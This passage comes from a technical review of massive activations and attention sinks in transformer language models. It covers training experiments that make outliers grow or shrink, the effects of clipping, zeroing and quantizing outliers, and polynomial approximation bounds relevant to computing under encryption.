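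This near-constant vector gives the token a near-constant key. In the example, the key is about 57.2 times one row of the key matrix plus 28.6 times another, whatever the text. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupied only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The key then gets the highest score on nearly every text, and the token becomes an attention sink. No sink forms in heads where the queries match ordinary keys just as well.

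To take half the attention from 999 other tokens with equal scores, an attention sink needs a score about 6.9 higher than theirs, and to take 99% it needs about 11.5. Softmax subtracts the maximum score, which puts the other tokens' scores that far below zero. In heads with strong sinks, these scores are therefore close to the cutoff of an approximate exponential that returns 0 below −13, like BumbleBee's.

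The near-constant vector also makes the cancelling step sensitive to approximation errors. A step-down block receives only the normalized vector, so the amount it adds hardly depends on the actual size of the massive activation. Suppose an approximation error at the step-up block of Llama-2-7B made all the massive activations 5% too large, so that the largest was about 2,685 instead of 2,557. Block 62 would still add roughly −2,557, leaving about 128. That coordinate alone would add 4 to the mean square at the last three normalization steps, where an ordinary token with values of magnitude 0.5 has a mean square of 0.25.

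### Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

The 2026 papers disagree about cause and effect. The single-layer study treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations, because the outlier makes the first token's key nearly constant. But its attention maps for Qwen3-4B already show a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that produces the outlier. The study suggests that the token's direction was already nearly fixed by then.

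The clearest evidence that massive activations cause attention sinks comes from an experiment on Llama-3-8B by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. In the layers with sinks, the first token originally received at least 30% of the attention on average in 85–100% of heads. After they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to that token, no head met this threshold.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the model's design. Holding the three coordinates with the largest massive activations at zero or at their median throughout the model reduced attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older designs that use a different normalization called LayerNorm, this attention rose slightly (from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia). The test used only eight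 sequences, but the contrast is large.

A second study of GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), seems to conflict with that result. Its interventions tied the sink to the key weights at the massive-activation coordinates, whereas zeroing the key weights at three random coordinates had almost no effect. The difference between the two studies' interventions may explain some of the disagreement. Clamping an outlier shrinks the divisor in the normalization and so enlarges all the other coordinates, while zeroing key weights doesn't affect the normalization.

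Other work treats attention sinks and massive activations as separate parts of one mechanism. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks reduce the mixing of information among ordinary tokens, and massive activations reduce the mixing between the sink token and the rest. After suppressing massive activations completely, the researchers could still restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers in softmax and RMSNorm both rescale the ordinary components around them.

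Sun and colleagues think the link between massive activations and attention sinks is a side effect of architectural choices. In their retraining experiments, changing the normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Some of the vision-language models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested also formed sinks on image tokens without massive activations.

Attention sinks can also help create outliers. In the vision-language models where image tokens had massive activations, Ngnawé and colleagues blocked those tokens from attending to the text token that acts as a sink, which suppressed the massive activation on 75–100% of images in nearly all the models. In these models, an outlier in the text creates a sink, which then helps create an outlier in the image.

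Most of these results are consistent if "cause" can mean either that sinks in a trained model depend on massive activations or that sinks cannot form without them. The first is true of trained Llama models, where removing one removes the other. The second is false in general, because models trained under different conditions can form sinks without massive activations. The first meaning matters more for shrinking the input range of RMSNorm in an existing Llama model, because deleting the outliers also changes where the model attends.

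### Why training produces them

Weight analysis explains how a model produces massive activations, but not why training produces weights that do so. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, find this puzzling in models such as Llama, where every block normalizes its input. A block's output therefore depends mainly on the direction of a token's vector, and the enormous length seems to serve no purpose. They also object that most experiments on trained models change the vector's length and direction together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the sinks.

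One explanation involves the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. When many later tokens attend to the first token, making it an attention sink, the gradients from all of them add up there. RMSNorm divides the gradient that passes back through it by roughly the root mean square of its input, so a token with a root mean square of 35 passes back about one-seventieth as much as a token with 0.5, all else being equal. On this view, the sink forms first, and training then makes its activations large because this keeps its gradient under control.

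Analysis of trained weights cannot confirm this order of events, because it does not show how the weights changed during training. Chen and Yao instead trained small Llama-style models with a modified attention block that weakens the gradient at sink tokens. The sinks remained and the massive activations shrank, as their explanation predicts.

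## Training experiments: what makes outliers grow and what prevents them

A researcher who trains a model from scratch can change one design choice, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the outliers still appear. This gives better evidence about causes than studying the weights of a finished model. Training takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use small models and short training runs.

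### Weight decay limits how large outliers grow

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), updates a weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay.

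McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the effect of decay on a model with 51 million parameters. They took a checkpoint from near the peak of the outlier's growth and continued training it twice on the same data, once with decay and once without. The median activation magnitude kept rising without decay but fell by 11% with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. The outlier itself was noisier and levelled off instead of declining.

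In a second experiment, McClendon and colleagues repeated the run with decay coefficients $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the outlier peak earlier, and the height of the peak scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. RMSNorm squares its inputs, so when one outlier dominates a token's vector, doubling the decay should roughly halve the largest input to the inverse square root.

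They explain the peak as a balance. The weights that write the outlier into the residual stream grow as long as the updates push them outward faster than decay pulls them back. If the relative push falls as $c/m^2$ when the outlier has magnitude $m$, growth stops at

$$\frac{c}{m^2} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

The exponent in the push was chosen to match the measured peaks, so the formula summarizes the sweep and does not predict it independently. It also does not describe the later decline. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the outlier shrank while the weights that produce it kept growing, and the cause is unknown.

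The effect goes in the same direction in much larger models. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the outlier's contribution to the mean square would rise from about 3,560 to about 36,800.

Training length and learning rate also affect the size of outliers. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered its maximum to 1,848, which is consistent with a rise followed by a decline. But longer training does not reliably shrink outliers, since Ling-mini's maximum was still growing after trillions of tokens. Raising the learning rate from $7.5\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ increased the maximum from 1,447 to 3,818, but at $1.2\times10^{-3}$ it fell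 to 2,723. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) measured the ratio of the maximum to the median instead, and found that it rose consistently with the learning rate under every optimizer compared.

### The random seed decides which coordinate carries the outlier

The random seed used to generate a model's initial weights affects which coordinate becomes the outlier. With the same design and data, the dominant coordinate in the 51-million model was 207 under one seed and 263 under another. Three released training runs of the open model Pythia-410m, each with a different seed, shared none of their top three coordinates.

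The outlier coordinates are settled early in training. In one Pythia-410m run, the final top three were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. McClendon and colleagues also found the same top three on ten unrelated passages of text. An engineer who wants to treat the outlier coordinates specially must therefore find them again for each newly trained model, but can rely on them within that model.

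As training continues, the outlier becomes more concentrated in a few coordinates. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three coordinates' share of the token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%.

Training also seems to regulate the token's overall size more than any single coordinate. When McClendon and colleagues erased the outlier in the 51-million model, further training rebuilt it. They then enlarged the token in two ways, by doubling the largest coordinate alone and by scaling the top 16 together to the same root mean square. Within 300 steps, training had removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. If a fix deletes one coordinate and training then continues, the large value may return in that coordinate or another.

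### Gradient sinks: why a large magnitude is useful

The gradient explanation of massive activations, by Chen, Lin and Yao, starts from the way attention carries gradients backward. In one attention head, the output for token $t$ is $y_t = \sum_j a_{tj}v_j$, where $a_{tj}$ is the attention that $t$ pays to token $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector of $j$. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the value vector of token $s$ is then

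$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{y_t}\mathcal L.$$

During backpropagation, a token's value vector receives gradients from the tokens that attend to it, weighted by the same attention weights as in the forward pass. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, and their gradients share a common component $\mu$. The first token's value vector then receives $500\mu$, while that of a token whose incoming attention weights add up to 1 receives $\mu$. Chen, Lin and Yao call the first token a gradient sink.

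Just after the RMSNorm that precedes attention, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. This was true both in models trained for the study and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gradients for the released models were computed after training, so they may differ from those during the original training.

RMSNorm offers a way to shrink this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. If $x$ is the vector that enters the normalization, $y$ is the result and $\gamma$ holds the learned scale factors, then

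$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal L\rVert.$$

A gradient 40 times the usual size is harmless to earlier layers if the token's root mean square is also 40 times the usual size.

Chen, Lin and Yao modified the attention block by adding a step called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the factor is small for them and close to 1 for most others. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient at the first token dropped from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times, and the massive activations shrank.

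V-scale also changes the forward values, so a control run weakened only the gradients, without directly changing the forward pass. The massive activations shrank in that run too, which is the best evidence for the account.

V-scale had little effect on quality. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without, though a few other scores fell slightly. Chen, Lin and Yao also rounded activations to 8 bits with one fixed scale for all tokens, which resembles a fixed approximation interval. After this rounding, the ordinary model retrieved almost none of the facts hidden in a 2,048-token text, while the V-scale model still retrieved many.

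McClendon and colleagues checked the bound by erasing the largest coordinates of the 51-million model one at a time. The product of the token's gradient and its root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the gradient was roughly inversely proportional to magnitude. They also point out that the bound explains why a large magnitude helps, but not what limits its growth. Weight decay provides that limit.

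When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only at positions from 1,024 onward, the share of attention heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. This is evidence against the explanation that pressure from sinks alone sets the size of the outliers, because fewer sinks should then have meant smaller outliers.

### Changes to the attention block

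If a head uses the first token as a place to put unwanted attention, giving the head another way to do nothing should make the outlier unnecessary. The 2024 study of massive activations tested this by training GPT-2 with explicit attention biases, learned parameters that can take up the attention instead of a token, and massive activations did not form.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a similar learned sink, but it is unclear whether they have massive activations because the evidence conflicts. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* finds none on their real tokens, while the survey of 27 checkpoints recorded a value of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. The first analysis averaged hidden states over layers, and the survey kept the largest value in 19.5 million tokens, so a rare outlier could show up only in the survey.

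Gated attention is the better-tested remedy. The model multiplies the attention output by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token's vector, so it can switch a head off. The table gives results for this and several other changes. The 7-billion-parameter models come from Sun and colleagues, and the 2-billion-parameter models, trained on 120 billion tokens, come from *A Unified View*. Perplexities for the 2-billion models are the exponentials of the reported final losses and are not comparable with those for the 7-billion models.

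| Change | Parameters | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 billion | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Gated attention | 7 billion | 202 | 10.0 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 7 billion | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input RMSNorm only on queries and keys | 7 billion | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 7 billion | 153 | 10.0 |
| None | 2 billion | 6,000 | 7.13 |
| Gated attention | 2 billion | 2,800 | 7.08 |
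| Gated attention and gated RMSNorm | 2 billion | 430 | 7.04 |
| Linear attention | 2 billion | 510 | 6.91 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 2 billion | 73 | 9.17 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, gating cut the outlier's contribution to the mean square from about 3,560 to about 10. The gate has to depend on the current token's vector. Gates that depended only on position or on the token's embedding left maxima of 1,755 and 1,966, respectively. The gate helped much less in the 2-billion-parameter model, probably because that model still had outlier dimensions, which gated attention does not remove. A gate also adds a sigmoid, so a system that runs the model under encryption has to approximate one more function.

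Other researchers modified or replaced softmax. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, improved a modified softmax that Bondarenko and colleagues introduced in 2023 so that it also worked for models that predict the next token. Sigmoid attention does not require weights to sum to 1, and sinks disappear, but its large initial outputs can make training unstable. Linear attention had a lower perplexity than the baseline in the table, but it also left outlier dimensions in place.

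### Changes to normalization

Sandwich normalization adds an extra RMSNorm to each block's output, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it removed most of the outlier, barely changed the attention sinks and slightly improved perplexity.

This result does not seem to carry over to other training recipes. The released Gemma-3 models also normalize before and after each block, yet gemma-3-27b-it had the largest activation in the survey, 696,320. One likely reason is that RMSNorm multiplies its output by learned scale factors, which can grow without limit during training.

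DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each coordinate separately, so an outlier in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. It kept activations small in both studies but hurt training in only one. In that study, the 2-billion-parameter model failed to train at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and reached a much worse perplexity at half that rate. Adding gates to both the attention and DynamicTanh brought perplexity back to 7.16, close to the baseline.

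### Changes to the optimizer

Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Because this rescales each coordinate separately, it can lead training to favour particular coordinates. McClendon and colleagues measured this effect in Pythia-410m. The raw gradients pushed the outlier's weights outward with a relative force of about $10^{-4}$, far too weak to offset a weight decay coefficient of $10^{-2}$. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded the decay.

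The Muon optimizer omits this division. It writes the gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and updates the weights with $UV^\top$, so the step has the same size in every direction. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with two changes to a Llama-style model of 1.4 billion parameters. They gave RMSNorm one scale factor for all coordinates. They still trained the embeddings with Adam, and added a learned matrix next to them to spread out any outliers that arose there.

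They measured outliers with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and grows with the weight of the extremes. After 100 billion tokens it was:

| Optimizer | Single scale factor | Embedding matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | no | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | no | no | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | no | yes | 703 |
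| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | no | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 |

Muon on its own did not prevent outliers. The experiment also has no run that combines Adam with both design changes, so it cannot show whether Muon was necessary. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) similarly argues that the optimizer's contribution needs to be separated from the architecture's. *Beyond Outliers* gives Muon some independent support, since Muon had the lowest ratio of maximum to median among the optimizers compared.

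Training with the full recipe was about 2% slower than with Adam, and average accuracy over ten tests, before any rounding, was 41.4% against 41.5% for Adam. Park and colleagues then trained on 1 trillion tokens and rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. The new model averaged 35.7% and the Adam model 26.5%, with several of the Adam model's scores near guessing. The new model had no massive activations, but its attention sinks persisted.

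### Whether models need outliers

*A Unified View* argues that outliers are essential to training because they let normalization rescale everything else. Its clipping experiments support this for ordinary models. Capping the residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter model at 100 or less made training diverge. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss was unstable and the result slightly worse. With gated attention, however, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003.

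The ordinary design depends on outliers for rescaling, but models that can rescale another way don't need them. *A Unified View* reaches much the same conclusion, since its gated models had lower losses than its baseline. Park and colleagues' model is a stronger counterexample to the need for outliers, because it matched the Adam model without outliers or gates. But it kept its attention sinks, so models may still need to rescale inside softmax.

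Removing an outlier from the residual stream does not always narrow the range of values that RMSNorm receives. One method in *A Unified View* multiplies the stream by a learned vector just before each normalization. In a model with gated attention, this cut the largest value in the stream from 2,800 to 640 at nearly the same loss. But the vector enlarges the chosen coordinates again before RMSNorm computes the inverse square root, so an approximation interval must cover the enlarged values.

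### From small runs to deployed models

Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on at most 200 billion tokens. Park and colleagues used more text, but on a model of only 1.4 billion parameters. Ling-mini had been trained on 20 trillion tokens by its last surveyed checkpoint. Comparing runs at a single token count can also mislead when outliers rise and then decline, because a change that only delays the peak can look like one that lowers it.

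Gated attention has the most support from large released models. *A Unified View* reports a peak of 38.5 in the residual stream of Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention. The gated Qwen3.5 models also have low maxima for their size, but the dense 27-billion-parameter version still reached about 1,850, so engineers need to measure each gated model's range before fixing the approximation interval.

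## Removing, clipping or rounding outliers in trained models

A saturating lookup table returns its end value for every input beyond its range, which in effect clips large inputs to the edge of that range. Because massive activations are rare, clipping them might do little harm. Several groups tested this by changing those few values in trained models and measuring how well the models still worked.

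### Setting outliers to zero or to their average

In 2024 Sun and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B up to the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model. They overwrote those few values once and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
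|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so the models without outliers did no better than chance. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

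Replacing the outliers with their averages over 100 texts from a different collection worked almost as well as keeping the real values. In Llama-2-7B the largest outlier typically varies by about 5.5% from text to text, so the model tolerates an error of that size. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, which are constants that the model uses regardless of the text.

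### Models that lose little

Owen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on a wider range of models, with the begin-of-text token included. The damage from setting massive activations to zero varied enormously. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
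| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

A model that gave every token in Mistral-7B's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 33,000. The edited model's perplexity of 26 million was far worse, which means it gave the correct tokens almost no probability. Setting the outliers to their average values left the perplexity of all ten models unchanged to two decimal places.

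Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models the edit would harm. Models whose outliers jump up early, stay level and drop at the end tended to lose more, but Gemma-7B was an exception. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest activation rises in several steps. The edit changes only one layer, so later layers in such a model may rebuild part of the outlier, although Owen and colleagues describe the edit as effectively eliminating it. The small losses in the last four rows may therefore understate what those models would lose if the outlier stayed at zero.

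### Which coordinates matter

Su and colleagues took six of the hybrid models that mix full and linear attention and set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, and perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1. Scores fell by about 5% of their original value on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but by 88% on one test of finding facts hidden in a long text. Setting four random coordinates to zero made almost no difference in the two models where they tried it.

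Removing fewer coordinates sometimes did little. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with one full-attention layer in every 12, average accuracy was 62.5% with all coordinates intact, 62.6% without the largest, 61.1% without the largest two and 25.9% without the largest four. An engineer who tests removing only one outlier could wrongly conclude that the rest are safe to remove.

Deleting an outlier also enlarges every other coordinate after RMSNorm, because it shrinks the divisor. To separate the two effects, Su and colleagues held the divisor at its original value while deleting the outliers. Substantial losses remained, so the later layers must also use the outlier's own value.

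Replacing the four coordinates with averages also lowered accuracy on four retrieval tests from 47.1% to 21.9% in one model. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the averages included all the tokens in the prompt. Most tokens have no outlier, so the replacement mostly removed the outliers.

Most of the first token's coordinates can be set to zero with little effect on accuracy if the right ones are kept. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes experiments on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that set coordinates of the first token to zero before each attention block, from layer 7 onward. Zeroing the 70% of coordinates with the largest RMSNorm scale factors left average accuracy over five tests at 64.6%, compared with 64.4% without the edit. Zeroing all the first token's coordinates lowered it to 37.9%.

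Removing the coordinates with the largest magnitudes instead cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 86.7% to 29.1%, so selecting by scale factor must have missed the most important outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* finds that coordinates prone to outliers have scale factors far below the average, for example 0.006 against 1, which is probably why the selection missed them.

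Magnitude alone does not always identify the values that matter. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed one direction, linked to a model's tendency to answer yes or no, from the activations of 19 models. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of them but by a factor of 15.4 in Gemma-2-27B, where the increase came from the first token. Even when all tokens with vectors more than ten times the median length were left unchanged, that model's perplexity was 2.6 times its normal value.

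### Why clipping differs from shrinking

RMSNorm preserves only the proportions between coordinates, so halving all of them would change nothing. Clipping shrinks only the coordinates above the limit. Suppose a token in Llama-2-7B has the two average outliers that Sun and colleagues measured, 2,557 and −1,507, and magnitude 0.5 everywhere else. Leaving aside the learned scale factors, RMSNorm gives:

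| | First outlier | Second outlier | Ordinary coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.011 |
| Clipped at ±100 | 44.1 | −44.1 | 0.22 |

Clipping changes the ratio between the outliers and makes the ordinary coordinates about 20 times larger, so the token's key, which is normally constant, also changes. *A Unified View* cites earlier observations that clipping massive activations in trained models often produces near-random output.

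In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained models with small outliers and no increase in perplexity, so the damage comes from removing outliers after training has fitted the other weights to them.

### How one outlier makes other values round to zero

Rounding preserves the outlier but damages the values around it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues recorded a maximum of 7,968, so an 8-bit scale that covers it has steps of about 63. The median magnitude in the token with that maximum is 13.9, which rounds to zero, as does every magnitude below about 31. Only about 1% of activations in that layer exceed 3.72, so a single scale for the whole layer would turn most tokens' vectors into zeros.

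Giving each token its own scale helps, but an outlier within a token can still make that token's smaller values round to zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measure such outliers with the crest factor, the largest magnitude in a vector divided by its root mean square. A 4-bit format has seven steps on each side of zero, so values with magnitudes below the root mean square times the crest factor divided by 14 round to zero. At a crest factor of 28, this threshold is twice the root mean square.

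The average crest factors measured at the inputs of the weight matrices in five models ranged from 7.5 to 47.2. They were highest at the input of the down matrix in the feed-forward block, where 93–98% of values rounded to zero. Those values held 19–31% of the vector's squared length. Rounding the inputs of all the weight matrices to 4 bits raised perplexity from below 10 to 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and to 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B.

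The damage from rounding depends on more than the size of the error. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream to 3 bits at a single block and tested whether models could still copy a pattern from earlier in the text. The models kept 0.1% of their accuracy after rounding, but 68% after random noise of the same size. Rounding sets many small values to zero together, and this coordinated error did far more damage than the independent errors from noise.

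Perplexity can also understate the damage. At the best 4-bit settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on questions that require stored facts fell by 10–23%. The lost facts were mostly ones that few other models knew.

### The 8-bit test

Chen and colleagues tested whether larger maxima lead to larger rounding errors in eight of the models they surveyed. For each model, they used 128 texts to set an 8-bit scale at the layer with the highest peak and 256 texts to measure the error. They reported the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which for activations $x$ and rounded values $\hat x$ is

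$$10\log_{10}\frac{\sum x^2}{\sum (x-\hat x)^2}.$$

One scale covered the largest value seen, and the other covered 99.9% of values and clipped the rest. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a maximum of only 122, had a signal-to-error ratio of 29.1 dB with the full-range scale and 26.3 dB with the clipping scale. Most models with medium or high maxima had 10–14 dB with the full-range scale and 0.2–0.4 dB with the clipping scale. The signal has about 800 times the power of the error at 29.1 dB and 10 to 25 times at 10–14 dB, while the two are nearly equal at 0.3 dB.

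The scores do not show which scale would harm the model less. Outliers make up much of the signal, so a scale that covers them can score 10 dB or more while erasing most ordinary values. Clipping preserves the ordinary values better but scores much lower because it loses most of the outlier. The scores are also only loosely related to the models' maximum activations. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have maxima of only 956 and 132, yet scored well below Qwen3.5-0.8B. Chen and colleagues tested one layer per model and did not measure the effect on the models' predictions.

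### How quantization methods handle outliers

LLM.int8() (Dettmers and colleagues, 2022) kept the outlier dimensions in higher precision and rounded the rest to 8 bits. SmoothQuant (2023) divided large activations by a factor and multiplied the matching weights by the same factor, which left the product unchanged. Later methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant used rotation, and PrefixQuant used prefix tokens. Chen and colleagues trace this history and point out that these methods transform or absorb the large values but do not remove them.

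Rotating a vector $x$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves the product $Wx$ unchanged if the weights are rotated to match, because $Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx)$. $Q$ is often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have magnitude $1/\sqrt d$ for a vector of length $d$. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, it turns a single outlier of 2,557 into 4,096 values of magnitude about 40. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found crest factors of only 3.5–3.9 after a full rotation. At the input of the down matrix, 19–22% of values still rounded to zero at 4 bits, but they accounted for only 0.5% of the squared length.

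After rotation, clipping becomes useful because no single value matters much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit rounding after rotation lowered the score on a test of factual questions by 11.6 percentage points when the scale covered the largest value. Lowering the limit to 70% of that value reduced the drop to 5.9 points.

Rotation shrinks outliers less when it is applied to separate blocks of a vector. The down matrix of Qwen3-4B takes vectors of 9,728 numbers, and QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix of that width. A common workaround rotates 19 blocks of 512 numbers separately, which shrinks a lone outlier by a factor of about 23, compared with about 99 for a full rotation. With the block rotation, the crest factor was still 7.0. Sathyanarayanan and Xu built a matrix for the full width and reduced the drop in score on factual questions from 11.2 to 6.0 points.

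Rotation followed by tuned clipping is now standard for 4-bit activations. All the methods that *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) compares on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models apply a Hadamard rotation before choosing a clipping limit. The choice of rotation method seems to matter less. In the 4-bit tests on Llama-2-7B in *ConQuR* (2026), every rotation method averaged between 57.9% and 58.3% accuracy over nine tasks.

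### What carries over to approximated functions

For most Llama-style models, an approximation interval cannot simply leave out the tokens with massive activations. These tokens are rare enough to fall outside a 99.9th-percentile limit, but the model fails without them. Replacing outliers with their average values worked, so an approximation can probably tolerate an error of a few percent in an outlier's value.

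Rotation helps less with RMSNorm than with rounding, because an orthogonal matrix leaves the length of a vector unchanged. The mean square is therefore as large as before, and the inverse square root must still be approximated over the same interval.

The experiments in this section changed stored values, but the model still computed RMSNorm, softmax and SiLU exactly. A saturating approximation instead leaves the outlier in the residual stream and computes the function incorrectly. When the mean square exceeds the range of a saturating inverse square root, the result is too large, so the normalized vector keeps its direction but becomes too long. Clipping the outlier changes the vector's direction but leaves its normalized length correct, so the damage from clipping does not predict the damage from a saturating function.

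## Calculation: how polynomials and lookup tables behave outside their interval

When an input falls outside the approximation interval, the size of the error depends on the form of the approximation and can be calculated with arithmetic.

### How the degree grows with the interval

The minimax error is the worst-case error that the minimax polynomial leaves. For a function $f$, an interval $I$ and a degree limit $d$, it is

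$$E_d(f; I) = \min_{p}\ \max_{x\in I} |p(x) - f(x)|,$$

where $p$ ranges over all polynomials of degree $d$ or less.

An engineer with a tolerance $\tau$ needs the smallest $d$ for which $E_d \le \tau$. Weierstrass proved that such a degree exists for every continuous function on a bounded interval (Sachdeva and Vishnoi, 2013, *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms*). Chebyshev showed that the best polynomial is the one whose error reaches its maximum size at $d+2$ points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm searches for this polynomial at a given degree, so Fan and colleagues have to try one degree after another.

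A Jackson-type bound describes how the interval affects the degree. If $h$ is half the length of the interval and $s$ measures the smoothness of $f$, then

$$E_d(f; I) \le C_f\, h^s d^{-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge h\,(C_f/\tau)^{1/s}\ \text{ is sufficient.}$$

If the constant $C_f$ stays the same, doubling the interval's length doubles the degree that is sufficient under the bound. A lower degree may also be enough.

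Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026) prove in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* that the minimax polynomial error for ReLU on $[-t, t]$ is exactly $t$ times the error on $[-1, 1]$. The error on $[-1, 1]$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the polynomial's degree. SiLU looks much like ReLU over a wide interval.

A lower-degree polynomial is enough for the exponential in softmax. After softmax subtracts the maximum score, it needs $e^{-x}$ for $x$ between 0 and some limit $B$. Aggarwal and Alman (2022) proved in *Optimal-Degree Polynomial Approximations for Exponentials and Gaussian Kernel Density Estimation* that the smallest degree for an error of $\delta$ is about $\sqrt{B\ln(1/\delta)}$ when $B$ is large compared with $\ln(1/\delta)$. With $\delta = 2^{-12}$, the degree is about 29 for $B = 100$ and 58 for $B = 400$.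 For $e^{x}$ on the same intervals, it is about $1.12B$, or 112 and 447.

The inverse square root in RMSNorm is the expensive one. It rises steeply near zero, so what matters is the ratio $\kappa$ between the upper and lower ends of the interval. A truncated series of Legendre polynomials, a standard family, has a worst-case error of $r^{d+1}$ times the function's largest value, where

$$r = \frac{\sqrt\kappa - 1}{\sqrt\kappa + 1}.$$

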